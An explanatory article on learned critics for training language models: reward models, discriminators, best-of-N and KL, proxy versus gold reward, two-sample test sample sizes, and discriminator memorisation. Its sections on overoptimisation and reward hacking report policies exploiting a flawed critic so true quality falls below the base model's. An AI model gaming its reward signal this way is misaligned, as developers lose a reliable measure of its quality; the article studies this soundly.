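# When learned critics have too little data to give a useful training signal

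## What is a learned critic, and what counts as harm?

A learned critic is a machine-learning model whose scores guide another model's training or the selection of its outputs. Developers use critics when nobody can write a formula for a good output, such as a helpful summary. People can still compare two summaries, and a critic can learn from those comparisons to predict which one people would choose. Developers then use its scores in place of human judgments because people could not read everything a training run produces.

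The policy is the model whose outputs the critic scores. It defines a probability distribution over outputs for each prompt. For example, a language model gives every possible answer to a question some probability, and the user sees one answer drawn from that distribution. The base policy is the policy before any optimisation against the critic, usually a language model that has already learned to follow instructions. A developer who leaves out the critic gets the base policy's outputs, so the base policy is the natural standard for judging whether the critic helped.

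A critic learns from a finite number of examples, so it makes mistakes, and optimisation favours high scores whether they come from quality or from a mistake. The number of examples needed depends on how strongly the critic's score is optimised and on what counts as harm. The research literature uses two standards for harm.

### Reward models, discriminators and value functions

The most familiar critic is the reward model. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction: take a language model and add a small layer that turns its reading of a prompt and a response into a single number. Each training example is a comparison, meaning one prompt, two outputs and a label for the better output. The standard way to learn from such labels is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden strength r and that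 the chance of one output beating another depends only on the difference:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The training loss for one comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gives to the label. If the model scores output A at 2.0 and output B at 0.5, the difference of 1.5 gives a predicted probability of about 0.82 that A wins. The loss is then 0.20 if the label favours A and 1.70 if it favours B. In the second case, training pushes the two scores toward each other and eventually past each other. A reward model that scored both outputs the same would give each a 0.5 probability of winning, so its loss would be 0.69 with either label.

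Adding 10 to both scores would change none of these numbers, so a reward of 2.0 means nothing by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, calls this kind of training logistic regression on reward differences. It therefore recommends judging a reward model by its accuracy on held-out pairs, its calibration and the behaviour it leads to downstream, rather than by its raw scores.

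A discriminator needs no preference labels. It learns to tell reference examples from the policy's own outputs, and the policy earns reward by producing outputs that resemble the reference examples. The idea comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs), introduced in 2014, in which a generator and a discriminator train against each other. Researchers have since applied it to language models. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye et al., 2025) trained small "student" models to imitate GPT-5-Chat using only its text. The discriminator used the Bradley–Terry loss, with GPT-5-Chat's response always treated as the preferred output. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses human demonstrations as the reference and combines the discriminator with a reward for verifiably correct answers.

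*Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the score a discriminator would learn from unlimited data in the teacher–student case. This ideal score is the logarithm of a ratio, plus a constant for each prompt. The ratio is the output's probability under the teacher divided by its probability under the distribution that supplies the contrasting examples. For the same prompt, an output three times as likely under the teacher as under the contrasting distribution would score log 3, or about 1.1, above an output equally likely under both. The score measures how closely an output resembles the teacher's, so it tracks quality only as far as the teacher's outputs are good.

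A discriminator can also keep learning while the policy changes, whereas developers usually train a reward model once and then freeze it. When Ye and colleagues froze their discriminator, the student began to write responses of up to 1,300 tokens after about 300 training steps, far from the teacher's style. They saw no such drift over thousands of steps when the discriminator kept updating.

In classical reinforcement learning, the critic is a value function. It predicts the return, which is the total reward still to come from a given point, such as halfway through a response. It learns by regression on the rewards the policy later received, so its targets change whenever the policy changes. If it predicted 0.6 and the response received 1, the difference (the "advantage") is 0.4, and because this is positive, the optimiser makes the choices in that response more likely. The reward still defines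 the goal, and the value function supplies the baseline.

There is some precedent for calling all of these "critics". *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* (Pfau and Vinyals, 2016) showed that a GAN can be viewed as an actor-critic method in an environment where the actor cannot affect the reward. Actor-critic methods pair a policy with a value function. Language models that compare outputs according to written instructions can also serve as critics, and some developers train models specifically for judging. Lambert notes that these judges have tended to score lower than ordinary reward models on reward-model benchmarks.

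### Best-of-N, reinforcement learning and KL divergence

The simplest way to use a critic is best-of-N sampling, which does not change the policy's weights. A program draws N outputs for a prompt from the base policy, scores each with the critic and keeps the highest-scoring one. Setting N = 1 applies no optimisation, and a larger N provides more outputs to choose from.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy generates outputs, the critic scores them, and an optimiser adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The loop then repeats. Most implementations subtract from the critic's score a penalty that grows as the policy moves away from a reference policy, usually the base policy.

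That penalty uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is also the usual measure of how much optimisation someone has done. For a given prompt it is

KL = Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where π is the optimised policy, π₀ the base policy, and the sum runs over all outputs y. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Identical policies have a KL divergence of zero. If the base policy answers yes or no with equal probability and optimisation shifts it to 90% yes, the KL divergence is 0.9 log 1.8 + 0.1 log 0.2, or about 0.37 nats.

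For best-of-N there is a convenient formula:

KL ≈ log N − (N − 1)/N

This gives 1.84 nats for N = 16 and 5.91 nats for N = 1,000. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) derives the formula by replacing each output with its rank. Let u be the share of the base policy's outputs that score below a given output. For a single draw, u is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. For the best of N draws, its density is N·u^(N−1), which is concentrated near 1. The KL divergence between these two distributions is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u over best-of-N draws, which is −1/N.

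The formula is an upper bound, as Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, though many papers had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. However large N becomes, best-of-N can at most pick the better output every time, so the KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is close to the true value when each output is so improbable that N draws almost never repeat one, which is often the case for long free-form responses but not for one-word answers.

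The formula does not depend on the critic's quality. At N = 1,000, a reward model trained on ten comparisons moves the policy as far as a perfect one would, provided neither produces ties. KL divergence measures the size of that change but not whether it makes the policy better or worse.

KL is also a poor measure for comparing optimisation across methods. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-N for the same amount of improvement, and for the same amount of damage. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to reward, and that drift still adds to the KL. So 6 nats from best-of-N and 6 nats from reinforcement learning are not comparable amounts of optimisation.

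### Proxy reward and gold reward

The critic's score is the proxy reward, and the true quality it should track is the gold reward. In ordinary use nobody observes the gold reward directly, which is why a critic is needed.

Studying the gap between them requires measuring gold reward many times during optimisation. This is expensive with human labels, because the differences are small and each estimate needs many judgements. Gao and colleagues instead treated a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth. They used it to label pairs of outputs, trained smaller proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels, then optimised against the proxies and measured the results with the large model. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses the same design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to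 4 billion parameters.

The design makes gold reward easy to measure and lets experimenters vary the amount of training data at will. But Gao and colleagues point out that labels can depart from what people actually want, and a synthetic gold model can't capture that error. A gold model is also unsafe as a training target. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) found in *Correlated Proxies* that enough optimisation could exploit their gold model too, so they chose not to train a language model directly on it as a comparison.

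### The stopping point and the break-even point

Gold reward can be plotted against the amount of optimisation, with the base policy at zero on both axes. The curve typically rises at first, because the critic is right more often than wrong about the outputs it is choosing between. It then peaks and falls, while proxy reward rises throughout. If optimisation continues long enough, gold reward drops below zero, the base policy's level.

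The peak is the best point to stop optimising. Every step beyond it does harm, in the sense that stopping would have been better than continuing. The crossing is the break-even point, where the optimised policy is no better than the base policy. Between the peak and the crossing, the policy gets worse with each step but remains better than the base policy.

A formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to their best-of-N results shows how far apart the points can be. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, gold reward is d(α − βd), where α describes the initial gain and β the rate at which it decays. The curve peaks at d = α/2β and returns to zero at d = α/β. KL is the square of d, so break-even comes at four times the KL of the peak. Take α = 1 and β = 0.5, values invented here to represent a poor critic, and measure gold reward in standard deviations:

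| N | KL (nats) | Gold reward relative to base policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.96 | +0.50 (stopping point) |
| 16 | 1.84 | +0.44 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 0.00 (break-even point) |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | −0.52 |

At N = 16, this critic gives a higher gold reward than the base policy but a lower one than at N = 6, so it helps by the first comparison and is already doing harm by the second. Some critics have no useful range because gold reward falls from the first step, which makes the base policy the stopping point. If a critic's scores are random noise unrelated to the output, best-of-N chooses at random, so gold reward stays flat and only computing time is wasted.

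The two standards run through the literature under overlapping names. Aouad and colleagues define overoptimisation as the regime in which raising proxy reward lowers true reward, which concerns the stopping point. Laidlaw and colleagues say that reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy, which puts the threshold at break-even. (Neither is the same as overfitting, where a model does worse on new examples of the task it trained on. An overoptimised policy may score superbly with the critic on new prompts.)

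In one of Laidlaw and colleagues' experiments, the same critic produced a small gain or a large loss, depending on how much the policy was optimised against it. The base language model had a true reward of 16.37. Training against the critic without any restraint lowered this to 9.16. Adding a penalty for leaving the base policy raised it to 16.81 with KL divergence and 16.94 with chi-squared divergence, which punishes unusual outputs more heavily. These gains are for the best penalty strength tried, and finding it requires the true reward, so a developer without a gold model to measure that reward should expect somewhat less.

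In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) called a proxy "unhackable" if increasing its expected return can never decrease the true one. They proved that, across all possible randomised policies, this holds only if one of the two reward functions is constant. No critic worth training is therefore guaranteed to be safe at every amount of optimisation, so a definition of harm has to specify the amount.

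### Data for training and data for checking

The number of training examples for the critic matters first, because it affects where both points on the curve fall. A raw count can overstate how much independent information those examples contain. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI had people rank between four and nine outputs per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 comparisons each, but comparisons that share a prompt are highly correlated. The largest training set in Aouad and colleagues' experiments had 300,000 comparisons, all from 1,000 prompts.

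The second quantity is the number of examples left over to check the critic. Gao and colleagues generated 100,000 comparisons and held back 10%. Held-out comparisons of the base policy's outputs show how well the critic ranks the kind of text it learned from. Locating the optimised policy on the curve requires new judgements of that policy's own outputs, which come out of the same labelling budget. When the budget is small, even the easier held-out check is weak. With 100 held-out comparisons, a reward model whose true accuracy is 60% has a standard error of about five percentage points, so a measured accuracy close to 50% would not be very surprising.

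## How many examples does it take to tell two kinds of output apart?

A critic can guide a policy only if its scores reflect a real difference between better and worse outputs, or between reference examples and the policy's outputs. The simplest form of detecting such a difference is two-sample testing, which uses a sample from each of two sources to decide whether the sources have the same distribution. One method is to train a classifier to tell the two samples apart and check whether it does better than chance. Developers do something similar when they check a new discriminator or reward model on held-out data.

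A short formula gives the number of examples needed to check whether two kinds of output differ. A critic that scores outputs one at a time has to learn what the difference is, which can take a hundred times as many examples.

### The classifier two-sample test

*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) sets out the procedure in five steps. Suppose a developer has 500 summaries written by people and 500 written by a model.

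1. Label every human summary 0 and every model summary 1.
2. Shuffle the 1,000 examples and split them into a training set and a test set.
3. Train a binary classifier on the training set.
4. Measure its accuracy on the test set.
5. Compare that accuracy with what guessing would produce.

If the two sources have the same distribution, no classifier can predict the test labels better than chance. The number of correct answers among n test examples follows a binomial distribution with probability 1/2, so accuracy averages 50%, with a standard error of 1/(2√n). For 500 test examples, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points, and an accuracy above 53.7% would occur by chance only about 5% of the time.

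This holds however bad the classifier is, because the test labels played no part in training. A classifier that has memorised its training set scores about 50% on the test set. The 5% false-positive rate applies to a single test, and repeating the test throughout a training run raises the chance of a false positive. For very small test sets, *Classification accuracy as a proxy for two-sample testing* (Kim, Ramdas and colleagues, 2020) describes a version that avoids the normal approximation. It shuffles the test labels many times, recomputes the accuracy each time, and checks whether the real accuracy is unusually high by comparison.

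A negative result is harder to interpret. *Conformal C2ST* (Bansal, Chen and Scott, 2025) points out that a classifier could fail to beat chance because the distributions match or because it is too weak to separate them. *Neural Wasserstein Two-Sample Tests* (2026) finds the same asymmetry in a newer kind of neural test. When the network is poorly estimated, the test loses its ability to detect real differences, but its false-positive rate doesn't change.

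The guarantee depends on the test examples being independent of the training examples. *Matching two-dimensional statistics does not certify three-dimensional transport in battery electrodes* (2026) uses the test to audit image generators. Each source supplied 4,096 images for training, 1,024 for deciding when to stop training and 1,024 for the final test. The real images all came from one scan, so the researchers divided it by position and left a 16-pixel gap between the parts. They also ran the test on real images against other real images and got the expected 50%. With text, putting one summary of an article in the training set and another summary of the same article in the test set would break independence in the same way.

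### The power formula

The power of a test is its probability of detecting a difference that exists. Suppose the classifier's true accuracy, over unlimited new examples, is 1/2 + ε. Lopez-Paz and Oquab's Theorem 1 gives the approximate power as

power = Φ( (ε√n − Φ⁻¹(1−α)/2) / √(1/4 − ε²) )

Here n is the number of test examples and α is the significance level, the false-positive rate the tester will accept. Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function, which converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, and Φ⁻¹(1−α) is 1.645 when α is 5%.

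The first term, ε√n, is the classifier's edge over chance, multiplied by √n because more test examples make the same edge easier to detect. The term subtracted from it is the smallest measured edge that counts as significant, on the same scale. The denominator is the standard deviation of a single right-or-wrong answer. With 100 test examples and a true accuracy of 60%, the calculation is (1 − 0.82)/0.49, or 0.36 standard deviations. This gives a power of 64%, so the test would miss the classifier's edge more than a third of the time.

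Solving the formula for n, with 5% significance and 80% power, gives these sizes:

| True accuracy | Test examples needed | Measured accuracy that counts as significant |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 40 | 64% |
| 60% | 150 | 56.6% |
| 55% | 620 | 53.3% |
| 52% | 3,900 | 51.3% |
| 51% | 15,500 | 50.7% |

Throughout the table, the number of examples needed is approximately n = 1.55/ε², where ε is the edge, so halving the edge quadruples the number. Raising the power from 80% to 95% increases the number in the 55% row from 620 to about 1,080.

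Large differences therefore take few examples to detect. Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained a network with only 20 hidden units to separate papers from different subject categories of a machine-learning conference. With between 138 and 394 test examples, it detected the difference in essentially every trial, for all five pairs of categories. Subtle differences take many more examples. With the battery study's 2,048 test images (1,024 from each source), a test would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if the classifier's true accuracy were about 52.7%, and a smaller chance if its accuracy were lower.

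Nobody knows ε in advance, so the tester has to choose the smallest edge worth finding and make the test set large enough to detect it.

### Dividing the data between training and testing

The table counts only test examples. The classifier also needs separate training examples, because a flexible classifier may score 100% on its own training set whether or not the sources differ. Moving examples from the training set to the test set makes the accuracy measurement more precise but tends to lower the accuracy itself. Lopez-Paz and Oquab describe this as a choice between simple classifiers, which learn from little data and leave more for testing, and flexible ones, which can find subtler patterns but need more training data.

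Kim and colleagues worked out the best way to split examples between training a classifier and testing it in one mathematically tractable case. The two sources are Gaussian distributions in many dimensions, with the same shape and slightly different centres, and the classifier is a linear discriminant, which separates them with a flat boundary. When each source supplies the same number of examples, it is best to use half for training and half for testing.

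In this setting, the classifier's edge over chance grows with the square root of the number of training examples, and the noise in its measured accuracy shrinks with the square root of the number of test examples. The strength of the result therefore depends on the product of the two numbers, which for a fixed total is largest when they are equal. By the same formula, a 90/10 split needs about 1.7 times as much total data as an even split for the same power.

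Holding back 10% of the data, as Gao and colleagues did, is sensible when the aim is to train the best possible reward model, but a half-and-half split is best for finding out whether a difference exists. A developer with 300 comparisons may not have enough data both to train a decent critic and to check it well.

### The same calculation for a reward model

Developers usually check a reward model by its pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it gives the preferred output the higher score. If its scores carry no information about the labels, each comparison is a coin flip and the number correct follows the same binomial distribution, so the table applies unchanged to comparisons. It takes about 620 held-out comparisons to show that a reward model with a true accuracy of 55% beats chance. With only 100, a test would detect the difference 26% of the time.

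Telling two kinds of output apart takes more comparisons if many of them share a prompt, and more still if some labels are wrong. Suppose a reward model ranks 60% of pairs correctly, but 20% of the labels are wrong at random. Its measured accuracy will average 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 56%, which raises the number of comparisons needed from 150 to about 430.

### How good is a classifier as a test?

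A classifier is an indirect way to compare two samples, and it can need more data than a direct test. Kim and colleagues compared the linear discriminant with Hotelling's test, a classical method that compares the two sample averages directly and is the best possible in their Gaussian setting. When the spread of the data is known, the classifier needs √π, or about 1.77, times as many examples as Hotelling's test for the same power.

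In their formula, splitting the data multiplies the number of examples needed by about 1.41, and reducing each prediction to right or wrong multiplies it by another 1.25. They recommend a specialised test when data is scarce and the likely difference is easy to specify, and a flexible classifier when the difference is hard to specify. Differences between two sets of text are usually hard to specify in advance.

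Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy (2023) studied how classifiers perform in the worst case in *Minimax optimal testing by classification*. A minimax sample size is the smallest number of examples with which any method can succeed against the hardest pair of distributions in a given class. They proved that accuracy tests reach this size for several broad classes, up to constant factors and in a few cases logarithmic ones, though they had suspected that reducing a classifier's output to yes or no would lose too much information. For sources with a finite list of possible outcomes, a very simple classifier is enough. It counts how often each outcome occurred in the training half of each sample and assigns that outcome to the source where it was more common, flipping a coin for ties.

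They also found that the most accurate classifier isn't always the best one for testing. One classifier might flag 51% of one source's outputs and 49% of the other's, while another flags 3% and 1%. Both have a gap of two percentage points, known as Youden's index, and therefore an accuracy of 51%. But rates near zero vary much less from sample to sample than rates near one half, so the second classifier needs only about a thirteenth as many test examples to establish the gap, provided the test estimates the two rates separately. A rare phrase that one model overuses would produce a gap like the second classifier's.

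Another option is to use the classifier's confidence instead of its accuracy. Cheng and Cloninger (2019), in *Classification Logit Two-sample Testing by Neural Networks*, use the logit, the logarithm of the odds that the classifier assigns to one source over the other. Their statistic is the average logit on one test sample minus the average on the other, so a confident correct answer counts for more than an uncertain one. In their experiments on synthetic data and handwritten digits, this statistic detected differences better than accuracy did.

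Their analysis also explains why two networks can give tests of very different power on the same data. The network may be too small to represent the ideal score, the training sample may be too small to identify it, or the optimiser may settle on a poor solution when a better one exists. More examples directly address only the second problem, so a test that finds no difference after a single training run is weak evidence that the two sources match.

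Bansal and colleagues use only the order of the scores. Their test ranks each output from one source among a fresh set of outputs from the other and checks whether the ranks spread evenly, as they would if the distributions matched. Their example uses two Gaussian distributions whose centres are half a standard deviation apart. The best boundary gives 60% accuracy. If a badly calibrated classifier shifts the boundary by two standard deviations, accuracy drops to about 51.4%, and the number of test examples required by the power formula rises from 150 to 8,000. This shift doesn't change the order of the scores, so the ranking test loses no power. Turning the boundary through 90 degrees, so that the scores don't depend on the direction in which the sources differ, reduces the ranking test's power to 5%, its false-positive rate.

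This is good news for reward models, because pairwise accuracy already depends only on the order of the scores. In the same Gaussian example, the ideal score ranks 64% of pairs correctly. Distinguishing that from chance takes 79 pairs, or 158 outputs, almost exactly as many as the ordinary test needs with a well-placed boundary.

### Detecting a difference is cheaper than learning it

All these tests give a yes-or-no answer about two whole distributions, but a critic has to do more because it must score individual outputs. To compare how many examples the two tasks need, suppose each source produces one of k possible outcomes, and let ε now stand for the total variation distance between the sources, which is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of outcomes. If this distance is 0.1, even the best possible classifier is right only 55% of the time on an equal mix of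 the two.

Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, established how many samples it takes to tell equal distributions from distributions at least ε apart:

testing: max( k^(2/3)/ε^(4/3), √k/ε² )

They contrast this with the cost of learning an unknown distribution to within ε:

learning: k/ε²

Both expressions leave out constant factors. Chan and colleagues use a distance twice as large as total variation, which changes only the constants. Gerber and Polyanskiy (2022) list both rates in total variation in *Likelihood-free hypothesis testing*. According to *The Optimal Approximation Factor in Density Estimation* (2019), k/ε² samples are enough for learning because they make the observed frequencies accurate for every possible set of outcomes at once.

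| Possible outcomes (k), with ε = 0.1 | Testing | Learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 215,000 | 100,000,000 | 460 |

Testing can be this cheap because of repeats. Chan and colleagues count how often each outcome appears in the first sample (X) and in the second (Y), and add up

((X − Y)² − X − Y) / (X + Y)

over all the outcomes that appear. An outcome seen once contributes 0. An outcome seen twice in the same sample contributes +1, and one seen once in each sample contributes −1. If the sources are equal, a pair of repeats is as likely to fall within one sample as across both, so the total stays near zero. If the sources differ, repeats within a sample become more common. The total can be decisive while the evidence about any single outcome is one or two sightings, which is almost nothing.

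*Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020) derives a sample size that grows slowly as the allowed chance of error shrinks. For k = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, cutting that chance from 10% to 0.1% requires only about 1.6 times as many samples.

The smaller sample count is enough to tell exactly equal distributions from clearly different ones, but a policy's outputs will almost never match a reference exactly. Telling a small difference from a large one is harder. Chan and colleagues cite a result that, for a fixed distance, this takes about k/log k samples, which is much closer to the number needed to learn the distribution.

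An invented example shows what a critic knows when it has only enough data for detection. Let there be 10,000 possible outputs. Source A makes half of them slightly common (probability 1.1 in 10,000 each) and the other half slightly rare (0.9 in 10,000). Source B does the reverse, so the distance between them is 0.1. Train the counting classifier of Gerber, Han and Polyanskiy on samples of different sizes:

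| Training examples from each source | Outputs assigned to the right source | Accuracy on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 57% | 50.7% |
| 100,000 | 67% | 51.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 92% | 54.2% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 55% |

With 16,000 training examples and 16,000 test examples from each source, the classifier two-sample test detects the difference about 80% of the time. Yet for 43% of the possible outputs, the classifier is wrong about which source produces them more often, so passing the test doesn't show that its score for a particular output can be trusted. If it were used as a discriminator to train B to imitate A, it would push B away from A's behaviour on that 43% of outputs. Its scores are still right on balance, so a little optimisation against them could help slightly.

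Gerber and Polyanskiy's main result quantifies the link between testing and scoring. Someone trains on n examples from each of two sources, then receives a batch of m new outputs, all from one source, and has to decide which source it was. For the numbers above, n times m must be at least about 100 million. A batch of 10,000 outputs needs 10,000 training examples per source, which is the testing rate, and a batch of 1,000 needs 100,000. A batch of 100 needs a million, which is the learning rate. With a much smaller batch, even someone who knows both distributions perfectly can't reliably tell which source it came from.

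A weak classifier can support a reliable test because the test pools thousands of outputs. Best-of-N sampling lacks this advantage because it picks one output based on that output's own score. Reinforcement learning averages over many outputs, but this doesn't correct a frozen critic's errors, because the critic gives an output the same mistaken score each time it appears.

Real text has too many possible outputs to count, so a critic must generalise from features that outputs share, and these worst-case numbers don't carry over directly. Detecting a difference still takes fewer examples than learning to classify in the settings that theorists have analysed. In the Gaussian setting of Kim and colleagues, with d features and a fixed signal strength, the number of examples needed for reliable testing grows roughly as √d, whereas accurate prediction typically needs a number proportional to d.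 With 10,000 features, that means about 100 examples for testing and 10,000 for prediction, up to constant factors. They also describe a limiting case in which the difference between the two kinds of output shrinks as the amount of data grows. Even the best possible classifier's accuracy on a single example then falls to chance, but a test built on a linear classifier remains within a constant factor of the best possible test.

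## When does a discriminator memorise its examples?

A discriminator usually trains on the same reference examples more than once. If it has many parameters and few examples, it can learn to recognise each one. It then gives those examples high scores and everything else low scores, including good outputs that are not in its training set. Its scores then no longer indicate how the policy should change.

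In image experiments, the fewer reference examples researchers used, the earlier in training the generated images began to get worse. There is less evidence for text. Recent text discriminators had between 15,000 and 200,000 reference examples, and their best-documented failure came from a shortage of up-to-date policy outputs rather than of reference examples.

### The ideal discriminator

In a generative adversarial network, the generator turns random noise into an output such as an image, so it plays the role of the policy. The discriminator D gives each output x a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is real. Training adjusts the discriminator to increase the following quantity, and the generator to decrease it:

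average of log D(x) over real examples + average of log(1 − D(x)) over generated examples

For a single output x, the discriminator's part of this is P_real(x) log D(x) + P_G(x) log(1 − D(x)), where P_real and P_G are the probabilities of x under the real and generated distributions. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best possible value:

D*(x) = P_real(x) / (P_real(x) + P_G(x))

The logit of D*, log(D*/(1 − D*)), equals the log density ratio, log(P_real(x)/P_G(x)). This is the ideal score for the text discriminators described earlier, without the constant for each prompt. A high logit means that the generator produces x too rarely.

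P_real is unknown, so training uses m real examples in its place, giving each probability 1/m and everything else probability zero. A generator almost never reproduces a real image pixel for pixel, so the formula gives D = 1 for every training image and D = 0 for every generated one. The data don't determine the score of a real image outside the training set. With a finite sample, the "ideal" discriminator is therefore a lookup table, and a discriminator can only be more useful than that if there are limits on what it can learn.

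### Distances that a finite sample cannot estimate

Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, worked out how much those limits matter. They treated the discriminator as a measure of the distance between two distributions. The distance is larger when the best discriminator can separate them better. In their definition, training generalises if the distance measured between two finite samples is within ε of the distance between the distributions themselves.

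If the discriminator can be any function, the distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average KL divergence of the two distributions from an equal mixture of both. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to log 2 for distributions that don't overlap. If the discriminator can be any function whose slope never exceeds 1, the distance is the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other.

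Neither the Jensen–Shannon divergence nor the Wasserstein distance generalises. Arora and colleagues took a Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, scaled so that a typical point lies at distance 1 from the centre, and compared it with a sample of m points drawn from it. The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two is log 2, the maximum, because a lookup table can perfectly separate a finite list of points from a continuous distribution. The Wasserstein distance is at least 1.1 for any m that grows only polynomially with d. In high dimensions, two independent draws lie about √2, or 1.41, apart, so a new draw is far from every point in the sample. Covering the space closely enough would take a number of points exponential in d.

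This leads to two opposite errors. If the generator matches the real distribution exactly, the true distance is zero, but the Wasserstein distance between a sample from each is above 1, so the critic's signal would keep changing a policy that is already perfect. If the generator has copied the training examples, the distance between samples is close to zero while the true distance is above 1, so the critic would give no signal to correct it.

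*Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* (2023) describes a simple check for copying. It divides the average distance from held-out real examples to their nearest training example by the same average for generated examples. A ratio above 1 means the generator's outputs are, on average, closer to the training set than new real examples are, which suggests memorisation.

### Limited discriminators need fewer examples but miss more

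Real discriminators are neural networks with a fixed number of parameters, p. Arora and colleagues defined the neural net distance as the largest gap between two distributions that any network in this class can produce. It does generalise. With high probability, the measured distance is within ε of the true one once each sample contains

m ≥ c · p · Δ² · log(L · L_φ · p / ε) / ε²

examples. Here Δ bounds the size of the terms being averaged, L limits how quickly the network's output changes with its parameters, L_φ does the same for the function applied to that output (such as the logarithm), and c is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified.

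The proof starts with one fixed discriminator. The chance that its average score over m examples misses the true average by more than ε shrinks roughly as exp(−mε²/Δ²). Rounding each of the p parameters to a fine grid leaves a number of distinct discriminators that is exponential in p. For all of them to be accurate at once, mε²/Δ² must exceed p times a logarithm, which is the bound. The bound doesn't depend on the generator's size, and a developer can reuse the same real examples for any realistic number of successive generators.

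The bound is of little use for estimating how many examples a discriminator needs. For a discriminator with 7 billion parameters and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 700 billion examples, before including the constant and the logarithm. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary, so a discriminator with far fewer examples may still work. The bound is more useful for showing how the number of examples scales. Halving the tolerable error takes about four times as many examples, and a more flexible discriminator needs more data.

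Limiting the discriminator's capacity can also prevent it from detecting a lack of variety. The same theorem implies that there is a distribution of only about p/ε² distinct points, up to logarithmic factors, that no discriminator with p parameters can tell apart from the real one by more than ε. More reference examples don't help, because the limit is the discriminator's capacity. As an extreme example, suppose a discriminator responds only to the length of a text. A policy could memorise one text of each length, use each as often as people write texts of that length, and get a perfect score with no variety among texts of the same length.

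Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *On the Discrimination-Generalization Trade-off in GANs*, analysed both sides of this problem. They measured a class of discriminators by its Rademacher complexity, which is its ability to fit coin flips. Give each of the m real examples a random label τ of +1 or −1, find the discriminator f in the class that fits those labels best, and average over many sets of labels:

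R = average of the largest value of (2/m) Σ τᵢ f(xᵢ)

If scores range from −1 to +1, a lookup table can match every random label, so R is 2 however many examples there are. A class containing only one fixed yes-or-no rule and its opposite can match random labels only slightly better than chance, so R is about 1.6/√m, or 0.016 for 10,000 examples. For networks, R falls between these two values.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the trained generator's distance from the real distribution exceeds the best achievable distance by at most the sum of 2R, a sampling-error term that shrinks as 1/√m, and any error left by imperfect optimisation. The discriminators in the class again define this distance. For discriminators with a fixed number of parameters, R also shrinks as 1/√m.

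For a discriminator consisting of a single neuron, they calculated that, with 95% confidence, the excess is at most 12.6/√m, so 16,000 examples bring it down to 0.1. In principle, a single neuron can detect any difference between two distributions, because some setting of its weights will give them different average outputs, but the gap between those averages can be tiny. When they converted the guarantee into a stricter distance, which considers every function of limited height and slope, the new bound was the old one raised to the power 2/(d + 3), where d is the number of dimensions. Leaving out constants and logarithms, 0.1 becomes 0.70 in 10 dimensions and 0.96 in 100, which guarantees almost nothing.

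A discriminator class can therefore be too small or too large. If it is too small, the policy can match everything the discriminator measures and still be far from the reference. If it is too large for the data, the discriminator can separate the two samples by their accidental features, and its scores then reward the policy for reproducing the accidental features of the reference sample.

### What happened with fewer faces

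Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, tested the effect of dataset size by training the same network (StyleGAN2) on random subsets of different sizes, drawn from 70,000 photographs of faces reduced to 256 × 256 pixels. They measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares 50,000 generated images with real ones using features from a pretrained image classifier; lower is better. They always compared against all the available real images, whichever subset the discriminator had trained on, so FID could reveal a problem that the discriminator's scores could not.

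Training began the same way for every subset. FID improved at first and then worsened, and it began to worsen earlier when there was less data. This is the curve with a stopping point described earlier, with FID as the measure of gold reward. Without any remedy, the images were generally poor in quality and variety when the training set had fewer than 30,000 faces.

The discriminator's logits for real and generated images overlapped heavily at first, but drifted apart as training continued. FID began to worsen at around the point where they no longer overlapped enough. Karras and colleagues also ran the discriminator on held-out real images. Its accuracy on these fell, and their logits moved toward those of the generated images. If the discriminator had only become better at telling real images from generated ones, the logits for the held-out images would have stayed close to those for the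 training images.

*Stop Throwing Away Discriminators! Re-using Adversaries for Test-Time Training* (2021) reports an extreme case in which a discriminator trained alongside an image-segmentation network classified its real training images correctly but labelled real validation images as fake. Its total validation loss matched that of a healthy discriminator that had converged to an uncommitted score for everything, so the difference was visible only when the loss was split into its real and fake parts.

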